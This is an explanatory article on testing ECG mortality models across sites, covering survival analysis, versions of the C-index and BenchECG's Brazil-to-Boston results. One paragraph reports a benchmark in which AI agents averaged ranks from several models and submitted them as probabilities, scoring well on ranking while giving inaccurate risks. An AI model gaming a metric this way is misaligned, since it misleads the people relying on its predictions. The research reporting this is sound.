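# Testing ECG mortality models on a different hospital's data: distribution shift, the concordance index and clinical reliability

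## What does it mean to test an ECG model on another dataset?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard ECG lasts about ten seconds and shows the heart from twelve viewpoints, called leads. Doctors use it to diagnose heart attacks and abnormal heart rhythms. Researchers have also trained neural networks to estimate from the same recording how likely a patient is to die in the coming years. A network trained on patients from one hospital or health service may work less well on patients from another. In their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that predictions of long-term outcomes often become substantially less accurate in such cases. Most of the public evidence on this problem comes from two datasets: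 CODE-15%, from primary care in Brazil, and MIMIC-IV-ECG, from a hospital in Boston.

### What the recording contains

Each heartbeat starts as an electrical impulse in the sinoatrial node, a cluster of cells in the right upper chamber. The impulse passes through a second node and a network of conducting fibres, and the upper and then the lower chambers contract. On the tracing, the P wave is a small bump that shows the upper chambers activating, the QRS complex is a sharp spike that shows the lower chambers activating, and the T wave is a broader bump that shows the lower chambers recovering electrically. A computer stores the tracing as a table of voltages, and ten seconds of twelve leads at 500 measurements per second comes to 60,000 numbers.

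Disease changes these shapes. Lin and colleagues describe how a thickened left ventricle produces taller spikes, a blocked coronary artery shifts the stretch between the spike and the T wave, and atrial fibrillation removes the regular P waves. Abnormal potassium levels also change the ECG, although their cause may lie outside the heart. Many of these conditions shorten lives, so even a conventional reading of an ECG gives some information about the risk of death.

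Neural networks seem to extract more from an ECG than a conventional reading does. Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor*, trained a network to estimate a patient's age from the ECG alone, using data from about 1.56 million patients in Brazil. Patients whose estimated age was more than eight years above their actual age died at 1.79 times the rate of patients whose estimated age was about right, after adjustment for actual age and sex. Among patients whose ECG was classified as normal, the ratio was still 1.53. Three doctors looked at 134 pairs of ECGs, each pair from two patients of the same age, and tried to pick the ECG with the higher estimated age. Their majority verdicts were not significantly better than chance.

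So nobody can confirm by eye that such a network is responding to something sensible. The evidence has to come from testing it on patients outside its training data, and how much the test shows depends a good deal on which patients are used.

### Pretraining, adaptation, selection, testing

Hospitals hold millions of ECGs, but far fewer that come with a record of when the patient died. Developers get around this shortage with pretraining, which means training a network on a large ECG collection for a general purpose before adapting it to a specific task. Pretraining often needs no labels. For example, developers can hide parts of a tracing and train the network to reconstruct them, or train it to give similar outputs for different excerpts from the same patient. The resulting pretrained model, also called a foundation model, turns a tracing into a list of numbers (features) that should be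 useful for many tasks.

*BenchECG and xECG* (Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these models, which were pretrained on very different amounts of data. ECGFounder used more than ten million ECGs with diagnostic labels, while ST-MEM and ECG-JEPA used about 200,000 without labels. The sources listed for the group's own model, xECG, add up to about 2.4 million recordings, but the paper's discussion gives a total of about eight million.

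Adapting the model to predict mortality requires patients with known follow-up. The pretrained network computes features f(x) from a tracing x, and a final layer combines them into a risk score, the weighted sum w·f(x). In linear probing, the developers freeze f and learn only the weights w. In fine-tuning, they train f as well, which for xECG means adjusting 57 million parameters.

Whether a model is fine-tuned or linearly probed on the new dataset affects what we can conclude from its test result. On a German diagnostic dataset, Lunelli and colleagues found that pretrained models scored between 0.923 and 0.931 after fine-tuning and between 0.867 and 0.917 with linear probing, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They argue that fine-tuning can overwrite the pretrained features and so hide differences in their quality. If they are right, fine-tuning makes a mortality model's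 result depend more on the patients used to adapt it, and less on pretraining, than linear probing does.

Training also produces many candidate versions of a network, and researchers must choose one. Lukyanenko, Mayourian and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Mortality Risk Prediction from Electrocardiograms*, trained more than 500 mortality models without a separate pretraining stage. They set aside validation patients, stopped training once the score on these patients had not improved for 20 passes through the data, and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They used the test patients only after making this choice.

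A fair test needs patients whose data were not used at any earlier stage, including pretraining. Lunelli and colleagues therefore exclude from their benchmark any model whose pretraining data include one of the evaluation datasets. They make an exception for CODE-15%, which the benchmark uses only for training and validation. The pretraining data for ST-MEM and ECG-JEPA included CODE-15%, and those for xECG included the larger collection from which CODE-15% comes. The benchmark's Brazilian scores are validation scores, so they come from patients whose data helped to select the model and may also have helped to pretrain it. These scores are therefore probably somewhat too high, which would also bias a comparison with Boston.

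### Where the test patients come from

The most common design is a random split within one institution. Lukyanenko and colleagues assigned 64% of patients in each of the two public datasets to training, 16% to validation and 20% to testing. They split by patient because the Boston dataset has about five recordings per person. Lin and colleagues note that networks can read biometric characteristics from an ECG, so if one person's recordings fell on both sides of the split, a model could score well partly by recognising people. Done properly, a random split shows that the model has found a pattern that holds for new patients of the same service. But those patients share their ECG machines, their doctors' referral habits and their system of death records with the training patients, so a model that relies on local peculiarities can still score well.

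Another design trains on earlier patients and tests on later ones at the same hospital. This is closer to real use, because a hospital would use the model on patients who come after the training data. It can show whether new equipment, new treatments or a change in who gets an ECG makes the model less accurate, but not much about how the model would perform at other hospitals. The Boston data allow only coarse comparisons over time. To protect privacy, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), the parent database of MIMIC-IV-ECG, shifts each patient's dates by a random amount and gives the true period only as a three-year band, such as 2011–2013. Researchers can compare 2008–2010 with 2017–2019, but not one year with the next.

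External validation tests a model on patients from a site that contributed nothing to training or selection. If the model has learned to rely on a peculiarity of its original site, that is unlikely to help at the new one and may well hurt. A difference in recording equipment alone can be enough to lower performance. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, warn of catastrophic drops in performance at sites with different ECG machines unless developers standardise how they process the signals. The external score reflects every difference between the two sites at once, so it can't show which of them affected performance. A good score at one new hospital also doesn't guarantee a good score at the next.

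How well a model appears to transfer to another dataset can depend on the measure used. On held-out patients from the original collection, the age-estimating network of Lima and colleagues had an average error of 8.4 years, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with true age. On ELSA-Brasil, a separate study of Brazilian public servants, the average error was again 8.4 years, but the correlation was only 0.57. The correlation probably fell because ages in ELSA-Brasil vary far less (a standard deviation of 9 years, against 20), and a narrow range lowers a correlation even when the errors stay the same size.

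Some external datasets are also more independent of the training data than others. The model was tested on SaMi-Trop, a cohort of patients with Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. SaMi-Trop had recruited its patients using ECGs from the same telehealth network that supplied the training data.

### The two public datasets

*CODE-15%* (Ribeiro, Lima and colleagues, 2021) contains 345,779 ECGs from 233,770 patients of the Telehealth Network of Minas Gerais, a public service that covers 811 of that Brazilian state's 853 municipalities. Technicians in primary-care facilities recorded the ECGs, and cardiologists read them remotely. The dataset includes survival data only for each patient's first ECG, so mortality studies can use about 234,000 of the recordings.

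The age distribution in CODE-15% partly reflects how the exams were sampled. The dataset is a 15% sample of a larger collection, and Lima and colleagues describe drawing about the same number of exams for every year of age from 16 to 85. Young adults and the very old are therefore more common in the sample than they were in the clinics. The standard deviation of age is 20 years in the sample and 17.6 in the full collection.

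MIMIC-IV-ECG holds about 800,000 ten-second ECGs from some 161,000 patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *MIMIC-IV-ECG*, the dataset's page on the medical data repository PhysioNet, Gow, Pollard and colleagues (2023) state that the recordings come from the emergency department, the hospital's wards and intensive care units, and outpatient centres. This contradicts Lunelli and colleagues, who call the patients an "ICU population", meaning people in intensive care. About 55% of the ECGs coincide with a hospital admission and 25% with an emergency visit. Johnson and colleagues report that 65,366 of the 364,627 people (18%) in the parent database, which now runs to 2022, had an intensive-care stay.

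The Boston patients are not a general population either, because the parent database includes only people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit at some point. MIMIC-IV-ECG adds their recordings from other occasions. Gow and colleagues describe a patient with three ECGs whose only hospital admission came three years after the first and six days after the second. Someone with an identical first ECG who never needed emergency or intensive care would not be in the dataset.

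The figures below on age, sex and death are those of Lukyanenko and colleagues, after they had removed unusable entries.

| | CODE-15% | MIMIC-IV-ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Care setting | Primary care | Emergency, inpatient (including intensive care) and outpatient |
| Years of recording | 2010–2016 | 2008–2019 |
| Mean age (standard deviation) | 50.7 (19.8) | 64.2 (17.1), averaged over recordings |
| Women | 59% of patients | 49% of recordings |
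| Patients who died during follow-up | 3.6% | 15.8% |
| Recordings followed by death within five years | 3.4% | 24.5% |

In the Boston dataset, the share of deaths depends heavily on whether one counts patients or recordings, because patients who died had an average of 8.6 ECGs each and the others had 4.3. This difference fits the hospital's routine. Gow and colleagues explain that staff repeat the ECG when a patient has chest pain or an abnormal rhythm, and may take one every day after a heart attack. A test that scores every recording therefore gives the most weight to the sickest patients.

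Lunelli and colleagues report higher five-year death rates than Lukyanenko and colleagues do, 4.7% for CODE-15% and 36% for MIMIC-IV-ECG. Part of the difference may come from censoring, which occurs when a patient's follow-up ends before five years. Lukyanenko and colleagues count those patients as survivors, which lowers the percentage. In both sets of figures, the Boston rate is more than seven times the Brazilian rate.

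To test a model trained on the Brazilian CODE-15% data on Boston recordings, Lukyanenko and colleagues first convert each Boston tracing from 500 to 400 measurements per second, the Brazilian rate, and add 48 zeros at each end to match the length of a CODE-15% file. They then rescale each lead using averages from the Brazilian training patients. The network computes a risk for every Boston recording with its weights fixed. The main score is the concordance index, or C-index, which measures how well the order of the predicted risks matches the order of the deaths.

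Researchers call the dataset used to train a mortality model the source site and the dataset used to test it the target site. Distribution shift is any difference between the two in their patients, recordings or outcomes, or in how these relate to one another. For example, about one patient in 28 died during follow-up in CODE-15%, from Minas Gerais, compared with about one in six in MIMIC-IV-ECG, from Boston, even though the average follow-up in Boston was a year shorter. A tracing that suggests a patient is unusually ill in a Minas Gerais clinic may also be ordinary on a Boston ward.

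## How is survival predicted from an ECG, and what does the C-index measure?

Most patients in both the Brazilian and the Boston data were alive when their follow-up ended, so a mortality model has to learn mostly from people whose date of death is unknown. Leaving them out would remove the healthiest patients, and treating them all as long-term survivors would be wrong for anyone who dropped out of the records after a few months. The methods for training and scoring these models come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with such incomplete data.

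### Survival, hazard and censoring

Let T be the time from a patient's ECG to their death. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T is greater than t, so S(5) = 0.9 means a 90% chance of being alive after five years. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard h(t) is the death rate at time t among people still alive at that time. Formally, h(t) is the derivative of −ln S(t), so S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the integral of the hazard from 0 to t. For example, a constant hazard of 0.02 per year gives a five-year survival of exp(−0.1), or about 90.5%.

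A patient is censored if follow-up ends before death, in which case we know only a minimum for the survival time T. For each patient, the dataset holds an observed time t and an indicator δ, which is 1 if the patient died at t and 0 if follow-up ended then. The Kaplan–Meier curve is the usual estimate of a group's survival from such data. At each time when a death occurs, the current survival estimate is multiplied by the share of patients under observation who did not die at that time. A patient who drops out after two years counts in these shares only for those two years.

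This works only if the patients who leave the study have the same prospects as those who stay. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), who urge researchers to "stop chasing the C-index", distinguish three cases in *Position*. Censoring is random if it is unrelated to the risk of death, as when the study ends on a fixed date. It is independent if it is unrelated to risk among patients who share the same recorded characteristics, such as age. It is dependent if it is related to risk even among those patients, and the observed data generally can't show whether this is the case.

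The Boston data probably don't meet the first condition. Lukyanenko and colleagues explain that follow-up there ends one year after a patient's last recorded hospital visit. Patients who stay well and never return therefore leave the data after a year, while those who keep falling ill stay in. They note that censoring in Boston indicates a lower risk. It is unknown how much of this link is explained by age, sex and the ECG, so the censoring could be independent or dependent.

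### One risk score per patient

The Cox model, named after the statistician David Cox, who published it in 1972, gives each patient the hazard

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(φ(x)).

The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the same for everyone and can take any shape over time. The score φ(x) is a single number, which in an ECG network is the final layer's output. A patient whose score is 0.7 higher than another's has about twice the hazard (exp(0.7) ≈ 2) at every moment of follow-up. The proportional-hazards assumption is that this ratio stays constant over time.

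Training uses only the order in which patients die or leave. Suppose that one of the patients under observation dies. According to the model, the probability that it is patient i is exp(φᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(φⱼ) over the risk set, which is everyone under observation just before the death, including patient i. The baseline hazard appears in every term of this fraction and cancels. Multiplying the fractions for all deaths gives the partial likelihood, and training minimises its negative logarithm:

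L = −Σᵢ δᵢ · [φᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(φⱼ)], where the inner sum runs over all patients j with tⱼ ≥ tᵢ.

Censored patients have no term of their own, because δ is 0, but they are in the risk set for every death that happened before their follow-up ended.

Take four invented patients:

| Patient | What happened after the ECG | Score φ |
|---|---|---|
| A | Died after 1 year | 2.0 |
| B | Left follow-up after 2 years | 0.5 |
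| C | Died after 3 years | 0.4 |
| D | Still alive after 5 years | 0.9 |

When A dies, all four are in the risk set, and A's share of the total is 7.39/12.99, or 0.57. When C dies, only C and D are left, and C's share is 1.49/3.95, or 0.38. The loss is −ln 0.57 − ln 0.38, about 1.54. Most of it comes from C's death, so training would mainly push C's score up and D's down.

Lunelli and colleagues print their benchmark's loss formula without the minus sign, and its risk set contains only patients with tⱼ > tᵢ, which leaves out the patient who is dying. Minimising the formula without the minus sign would give the lowest scores to the patients who die first. Leaving the dying patient out of the sum means that the fraction is no longer a probability, and training could lower the loss without limit by raising the score of the first patient to die. *On The C-Statistics For Evaluating Overall Adequacy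 Of Risk Prediction Procedures* (Uno, Cai and colleagues, 2009) uses the standard risk set, which includes the dying patient. The mistakes are probably only in the printed formula, because the trained models rank patients better than chance.

Neural networks are trained on data in batches, so the risk set is usually a small batch of patients. Lukyanenko and colleagues loaded 256 recordings at a time. In the Brazilian data, about nine of these would come from patients who died. A batch without any deaths has no terms in its Cox loss, so they replaced one recording in any such batch with one from a randomly chosen patient who had died.

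A Cox score alone ranks patients but doesn't give a probability. Adding 10 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction in the loss by the same number, so the loss stays the same and the scores have no natural zero. To convert a score into a probability, researchers need the baseline survival S₀(t), which they raise to the power exp(φ(x)) to get S(t | x). If baseline survival at five years is 99%, a score of 2.0 means a 7% risk of dying within five years. If baseline survival is 90%, the same score means a 54% risk. Researchers can estimate the baseline from patients with known outcomes, but they don't need it to compute a C-index, so a study can report how well a Brazilian model ranks Boston patients without predicting any patient's probability of death.

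### A full survival curve

Proportional hazards may be a poor assumption for hospital ECGs. A patient having a heart attack may be in great danger for a month and much safer afterwards, while a slowly failing heart may raise the risk for years. Discrete-time models allow for this by dividing follow-up into intervals and predicting the risk in each one separately. Lukyanenko and colleagues used 100 time points, spaced about four weeks apart in the Brazilian data and seven in the Boston data.

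In LogisticHazard, one of these models, the network outputs hₖ, the probability that a patient alive at the start of interval k dies during it. The probability of surviving to the end of interval k is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₖ). If the first three values are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, the patient's chance of surviving all three intervals is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 84%.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the patient's observed outcome. For a patient who died in the third interval, that probability is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.10, and the loss is 2.37. For a patient who left the study at the end of the second interval, it is 0.98 × 0.95, and the loss is 0.07. The loss for a censored patient therefore uses only the known fact that they survived for a certain time.

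DeepHit directly outputs the probability of death in each interval, as shares of a total probability of one. One part of its loss rewards a high probability for the interval in which the patient died or, for censored patients, for the time after they left. Another part compares pairs of patients and penalises the model if a patient who died had a lower predicted risk at the time of death than a patient who lived longer. This second part is very close to the C-index, so training on it affects how DeepHit scores on some versions of that measure.

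Both models give a probability for any horizon without a separate baseline. But those probabilities come from the death rates at the source site, and the method does not adjust them to another hospital.

### A classifier followed by a Cox regression

The simplest approach trains a network on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient dies within five years. The network learns to output one number that separates the two groups. The developers then enter this number into an ordinary Cox regression, as they would any other medical measurement. Lukyanenko and colleagues fitted this regression on the validation patients. If the network's output is the only input, the regression multiplies it by a constant. If the constant is positive, the regression leaves the order of the patients unchanged and adds only a time scale. Developers can also add age and sex to the regression.

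The classifier treats a death after one week and a death after four years and eleven months as the same outcome. It also needs a label for patients who left before the five years were up. Many studies exclude them, which can distort the data severely. Lukyanenko and colleagues give the example of a study of 1,000 people in which, each year, 90% drop out and 1% die. After two years, 11 people have died and only 8 are still under observation. Excluding the dropouts leaves 19 people, 58% of whom died, although the true two-year risk is about 2%.

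Counting such patients as survivors, as Lukyanenko and colleagues do, gives 11 deaths in 1,000 in the same example, or 1.1%. This is much closer to the true figure but still only about half of it. The error grows with the horizon because more patients leave follow-up before a later date. A short horizon avoids most of the problem but leaves fewer deaths to learn from. Longer horizons were associated with a higher C-index in the Brazilian dataset and a lower one in the Boston dataset, so a developer can't assume that a horizon that worked on one dataset will suit another.

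### Counting ordered pairs

For two randomly chosen patients i and j, the C-index is

C = P(φᵢ > φⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ),

the probability that the patient who died earlier had the higher score. With censored data, researchers can check this only for comparable pairs, in which it is certain who died first. A pair is comparable if one patient died while the other was still under observation. The estimate is the number of comparable pairs in the right order divided by the number of all comparable pairs. If two patients have the same score, most software can count the pair as half right.

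The four patients from the table form six pairs, of which four are comparable. A died while B, C and D were all under observation, and C died while D was still under observation. B and C are not comparable, because B left a year before C died and may have died during that year. B and D are not comparable either, since neither is known to have died. A has the highest score, so all three of A's pairs are in the right order. C died before D but has the lower score, 0.4 against 0.9, so that pair is in the wrong order. Three of the four comparable pairs are in the right order, so the C-index is 0.75.

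### Harrell, Uno and Antolini

Frank Harrell and colleagues proposed this simple count in 1982, and it is still the most common version. Its weakness is that it includes a pair only if neither patient has left the study by the time of the first death. Early deaths meet this condition more often than late ones, so they get more weight. Uno and colleagues show that Harrell's estimate therefore depends on how long the study followed its patients, even in a very large sample. Two hospitals with identical patients and identical models could get different scores because one followed its patients for longer.

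*Review and evaluation of performance measures for survival prediction models* points out that this happens even if censoring is unrelated to risk. *Evaluating Survival Models*, a user guide for the widely used software package scikit-survival, warns that the estimate is too high when much of the test data is censored. One would expect an upward bias if early deaths are easier to predict than late ones. CODE-15% is an extreme case, with about 96% of its patients censored.

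Uno and colleagues' version corrects for the missing pairs. It estimates G(t), the probability that a patient is still under observation at time t, and weights each pair by 1/G(t)², where t is the time of the first death. The probability is squared because both patients must still be under observation. If that probability is one half, the pair counts four times.

In the four-patient example, nobody has left the study when A dies, so A's three pairs each have a weight of 1. Of the three patients under observation after two years, one leaves, so G falls to 2/3 and the pair of C and D has a weight of 2.25. Uno's version gives 3/5.25, or 0.57, compared with 0.75 for Harrell's.

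Very late deaths can get enormous weights because hardly anyone is still under observation by then. Uno and colleagues therefore count only pairs in which the first death occurs before a chosen time τ. In the example, setting τ at two years would leave only A's pairs, and the score would be 1. Uno and colleagues tested the method on 3,087 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, most of them followed for 10 to 13 years. For a τ of 8, 10 or 12 years, their estimates were very close to Harrell's 0.75. At 14 years, few participants were left, and the uncertainty was much larger.

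The correction assumes that censoring is unrelated both to survival and to the patient's characteristics. Researchers can relax the second assumption by letting G depend on age or other recorded data, but no common version of the correction remains unbiased under dependent censoring. In a simulation, Lillelund and colleagues strengthened the link between censoring and death while keeping the type of model fixed. The true C-index fell from 0.634 to 0.609, but estimates from the censored data could rise. Because of how follow-up ends in Boston, Uno's weights may not fully correct scores there.

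Harrell's and Uno's versions both need one score per patient, but some models predict a whole survival curve, and two patients' curves can cross. Suppose patient P has a predicted survival of 70% at one year and 65% at five, and patient Q has 90% and 50%. P is at higher risk over the first year, but Q is over five years. Antolini, Boracchi and Biganzoli (2005), in *A time dependent discrimination index for survival data*, solve this by comparing the two curves at the time when the first of the two patients dies. If P dies at one year, the model has ranked the pair correctly, because 70% is lower than 90%. If P dies at five years and Q is still alive, the model has ranked them incorrectly, because 65% is higher than 50%. If the curves never cross, as in a Cox model, the index is the same as Harrell's. It doesn't weight for censoring, so it has the same bias as Harrell's.

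*The C-index Multiverse* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice can matter. The researchers trained five models on data from 1,937 breast cancer patients and scored them with many software packages. The table compares Antolini's version with one that uses Uno-type weights and is limited to the first ten years. The ten-year limit only determines which pairs count. For the weighted version, each patient's score is the area under their predicted survival curve over 355 months (almost 30 years), which is the expected survival time within that period.

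| Model | Weighted version, first ten years | Antolini's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | 0.635 | 0.632 |
| DeepSurv (a neural network with the Cox loss) | 0.640 | 0.634 |
| Cox-Time (a neural network whose risk ratios can change over time) | 0.641 | 0.649 |
| Random survival forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.640 | 0.659 |
| DeepHit | 0.591 | 0.660 |

DeepHit moves from last place to first. The margin of error is about ±0.025, so DeepHit's difference is too large to be chance, though most of the others could be. Sierra and colleagues attribute it to DeepHit's pairwise loss, which rewards the same ordering that Antolini's index measures. The two Cox-type models barely change, as expected from the theory. Sierra and colleagues also warn of "C-hacking", in which researchers report whichever version of the C-index favours their own model.

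The ECG studies don't fully specify how they calculated the C-index. Lunelli and colleagues define it in words but don't name a version in their methods. Because their models use the Cox loss, Harrell's and Antolini's versions should give nearly the same result, but Uno's might not. Lukyanenko and colleagues used Antolini's version from the software package pycox and report weighting it with Kaplan–Meier estimates. According to Sierra and colleagues, pycox applies no censoring weights to this index. It accepts an estimate of the censoring pattern but uses it only for other measures, which can mislead users. The published scores are therefore probably unweighted, and a small difference between the two studies may come from the calculation rather than the models.

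### AUROC at a fixed horizon

Many medical studies instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This curve plots the share of deaths that a model flags against the share of survivors it wrongly flags, for every possible alarm threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died before time t had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who was alive after t.

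AUROC differs from the C-index in which pairs it counts. AUROC at five years ignores pairs in which both patients died within five years, even if one died in the first week. In the four-patient example, AUROC at 18 months compares A with B, C and D and is 1. AUROC at four years compares A and C with D and is 0.5. It leaves out B, whose status at that point is unknown. The C-index for the same scores was 0.75.

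*Survival model predictive accuracy and ROC curves* (Heagerty and Zheng, 2005) connects the C-index to the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC at a given time is the probability that someone who dies then had a higher risk score than someone who lives longer. The C-index is a weighted average of these probabilities over the whole follow-up. Longer follow-up adds later deaths to the average, and a ten-second ECG may predict a death ten years away less well than one next month.

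Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2019), in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, show how much the result can depend on the measure and the length of follow-up. They scored one Cox model's five-year predictions on the pbc dataset, which has up to 13 years of follow-up. AUROC at five years was 0.89. Uno's C-index was 0.83 when they cut follow-up off at five years and 0.77 when they used all of it, while Harrell's was 0.84 and 0.82. On another dataset Uno's C-index rose with longer follow-up, so no simple correction is possible. The public ECG datasets also differ in length of follow-up, with at most 7.7 years in Brazil and almost 13 in Boston. This could explain part of any difference between a model's C-index at the two sites, unless the researchers use the same cut-off for both.

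Blanche and colleagues have a more basic objection to using the C-index for questions like "will this patient be alive in five years?". They construct a population in which a marker affects when people die but not whether they die within one year, so everyone's one-year risk is 63%. A Cox model based on the marker has a C-index of 0.619, higher than the 0.5 for the true one-year risks, even though no prediction can be better than the true risks. AUROC at one year is correctly 0.5 for both, because nothing can distinguish those who will die within the year from those who won't. The problem can't arise if hazards are proportional, but researchers can rarely be sure they are.

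When computing AUROC, Lukyanenko and colleagues again count patients who left before the horizon as survivors. Some of these labels are wrong, which affects their AUROC figures but not their C-index figures.

### What a good ranking leaves out

The C-index depends only on the order of the scores. A model that predicts five-year risks of 1%, 2% and 3% has the same C-index as one that predicts 30%, 60% and 90% for the same patients. Lillelund and colleagues mention that a model could predict every survival time to be twice its true length and still have a perfect C-index. Such errors matter more than the order to a doctor who wants to tell a patient their chances or start treatment above a certain risk.

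The size of the difference between two patients' risks does not affect the C-index either. Ranking a patient with a 60% risk below one with a 1% risk lowers it as much as reversing two patients at 30% and 31%. *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models* (2026) proposes a measure in which concordance varies continuously with the gap between two risk scores, but unlike the ordinary C-index, this measure needs a statistical model to link the gap to the probability of a correct order.

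Many pairs are also irrelevant to any decision. A clinic learns nothing when a model ranks an 85-year-old with heart failure as higher risk than a healthy 20-year-old, but the pair still counts fully toward the C-index. The C-index is higher in a population with many such easy pairs, so a hospital's case mix affects the score even if the model works equally well there.

Despite this, most survival studies use the C-index as their main measure. Lillelund and colleagues cite an earlier review in which the share was more than 80%. In their own survey of 92 papers from 2023 to 2025, about 72% used measures that didn't match the stated aim or relied on censoring assumptions without justifying them. Some of these papers aimed to predict when an event would happen but tested only the ranking. *The C-index illusion* (2026) reports the same reliance on the C-index outside medicine, for example in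 engineering.

Optimising the ranking alone can make the probabilities worse. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-MD-bench*, had AI agents build models for 15 medical prediction tasks, including survival tasks scored with Antolini's index. The two best agents beat simple baseline models on the main scores. But on the survival tasks their predicted probabilities were off by 6 to 8 percentage points on average, against less than 3 for the baselines. Across all tasks, three quarters of the excess error came from runs in which an agent had averaged the ranks from several models and submitted the result as probabilities. Averaging ranks doesn't hurt a ranking score, but the result isn't an estimate of risk. When the researchers added accurate probabilities to the stated goal on a diabetes task, the average error fell from 17 to under 2 percentage points, and AUROC, which measures ranking,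 stayed about the same.

Lillelund and colleagues also present the case for the C-index. It doesn't require accurate absolute risks, so researchers can compare models across populations with different death rates. When it improves, other measures often improve too. And if censoring biases the score, the bias should be similar for two models tested on the same data, so comparing them would still be fair. Lillelund and colleagues reply that the bias may differ if the models treat censoring differently. Comparing results from Brazil and Boston adds a further problem, because the two datasets have different censoring and nothing ensures that the biases cancel.

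The C-index is easiest to defend for triage. A clinic that can offer only a fixed number of heart scans needs to know who should come first, not each patient's exact risk. Lillelund and colleagues agree that a ranking measure such as the C-index is the right choice for allocating a scarce resource. Even then, the C-index averages over many pairs that don't affect the allocation. If a clinic picks 10 patients out of 100, there are 4,950 pairs, but only 900 of them match a patient who gets a scan with one who doesn't. A model could raise its C-index by ranking the other 90 patients better, and the same 10 would still get the scans.

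## How well do pretrained models tuned in Brazil rank patients in Boston?

For BenchECG, a benchmark of ten tasks on eight public datasets, Lunelli and colleagues tuned five pretrained models to predict mortality on CODE-15%, the Brazilian primary-care data. They then scored the models on MIMIC-IV-ECG, the recordings from the Boston hospital. They did the same with a sixth network that had not been pretrained. All six ranked patients less well in Boston than in Brazil. xECG, the best of the six in Boston, had a C-index of 0.817 in Brazil and 0.710 in Boston, so the share of comparable pairs it put in the wrong order rose from about 18% to 29%.

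The results come from a preprint that Lunelli and colleagues posted on 12 September 2025 and have not revised since.

### The six models

ST-MEM and ECG-JEPA are transformers, networks that cut a tracing into pieces and relate every piece to every other. Both learned by filling in hidden pieces. ST-MEM reconstructed the missing voltages, while ECG-JEPA predicted features that describe those pieces more abstractly. ECGFounder is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the tracing, and learned to predict doctors' diagnoses.

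xECG is built on the xLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the tracing piece by piece and carries a memory along. Its pretraining method, SimDINOv2, comes from computer vision and uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The teacher sees long excerpts of an ECG. The student sees long and short ones, some with parts hidden, and learns to produce the same output as the teacher, whose weights slowly follow the student's. If a patient has several ECGs, the excerpts can come from different recordings, which favours features that stay the same from one visit to the next.

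The other two networks are variations on xECG. The SimDINOv2 transformer has the same pretraining but a different architecture, and the supervised xLSTM has the same architecture but no pretraining.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining task | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 85 million | Reconstruct hidden voltages | CODE-15%, Chapman and Ningbo (about 200,000 ECGs) |
| ECG-JEPA | 85 million | Predict hidden features | Same as ST-MEM |
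| ECGFounder | 31 million | Predict diagnoses | Harvard-Emory database (over 10 million ECGs) |
| xECG | 57 million | SimDINOv2 | CODE, Chapman, Ningbo and INCART |
| SimDINOv2 transformer | 85 million | SimDINOv2 | Same as xECG |
| Supervised xLSTM | 57 million | None | None |

CODE-15% comes from CODE, a larger Brazilian collection. Chapman and Ningbo are Chinese datasets with about 45,000 ECGs in total. INCART consists of 75 half-hour recordings.

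### Scores in Brazil and Boston

Lunelli and colleagues trained each model five times with the Cox loss, for 30 passes through the data. Each run used a new random division of CODE-15% into training and validation patients. They kept the version with the best C-index on the validation patients and then scored it on MIMIC-IV-ECG. They did this twice for each pretrained model, once with fine-tuning and once with linear probing, which trains only the final layer. The table shows averages over the five runs. The gap is the Brazilian score minus the Boston score. The table uses the gaps Lunelli and colleagues report, so some differ by 0.001 from the difference between the rounded scores.

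| Model | Brazil, fine-tuned | Boston, fine-tuned | Gap | Brazil, linear probing | Boston, linear probing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xECG | 0.817 | 0.710 | 0.107 | 0.811 | 0.703 | 0.108 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.827 | 0.706 | 0.122 | 0.830 | 0.706 | 0.124 |
| SimDINOv2 transformer | 0.785 | 0.701 | 0.084 | 0.779 | 0.695 | 0.084 |
| ST-MEM | 0.774 | 0.694 | 0.080 | 0.755 | 0.697 | 0.058 |
| ECGFounder | 0.822 | 0.688 | 0.134 | 0.817 | 0.683 | 0.134 |
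| Supervised xLSTM (all weights trained from scratch) | 0.650 | 0.630 | 0.020 | – | – | – |

The Boston scores of the pretrained models varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 0.001 to 0.004. These reflect only randomness in training and the choice of Brazilian patients. They don't measure how much the scores would change with a different sample of Boston patients, because every run was tested on the same ones. With tens of thousands of deaths, that uncertainty is probably only a few thousandths, but xECG's lead over ECG-JEPA is also only a few thousandths.

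A model's rank in Brazil was a poor guide to its rank in Boston. After fine-tuning, ECGFounder came second in Brazil and last of the five pretrained models in Boston, while xECG rose from third to first. The rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, is 0.2 for the five fine-tuned models and 0.3 with linear probing. Five models are too few for a reliable correlation, but ECGFounder fell from second to last with both methods. The Brazilian scores were still of some use, because ECG-JEPA was near the top in both places and the network without pretraining was far behind in both. *PACE-ECG* (2026), which tests another pretraining method on internal and external patients, also concludes that good scores on familiar data don't show that a model will generalise.

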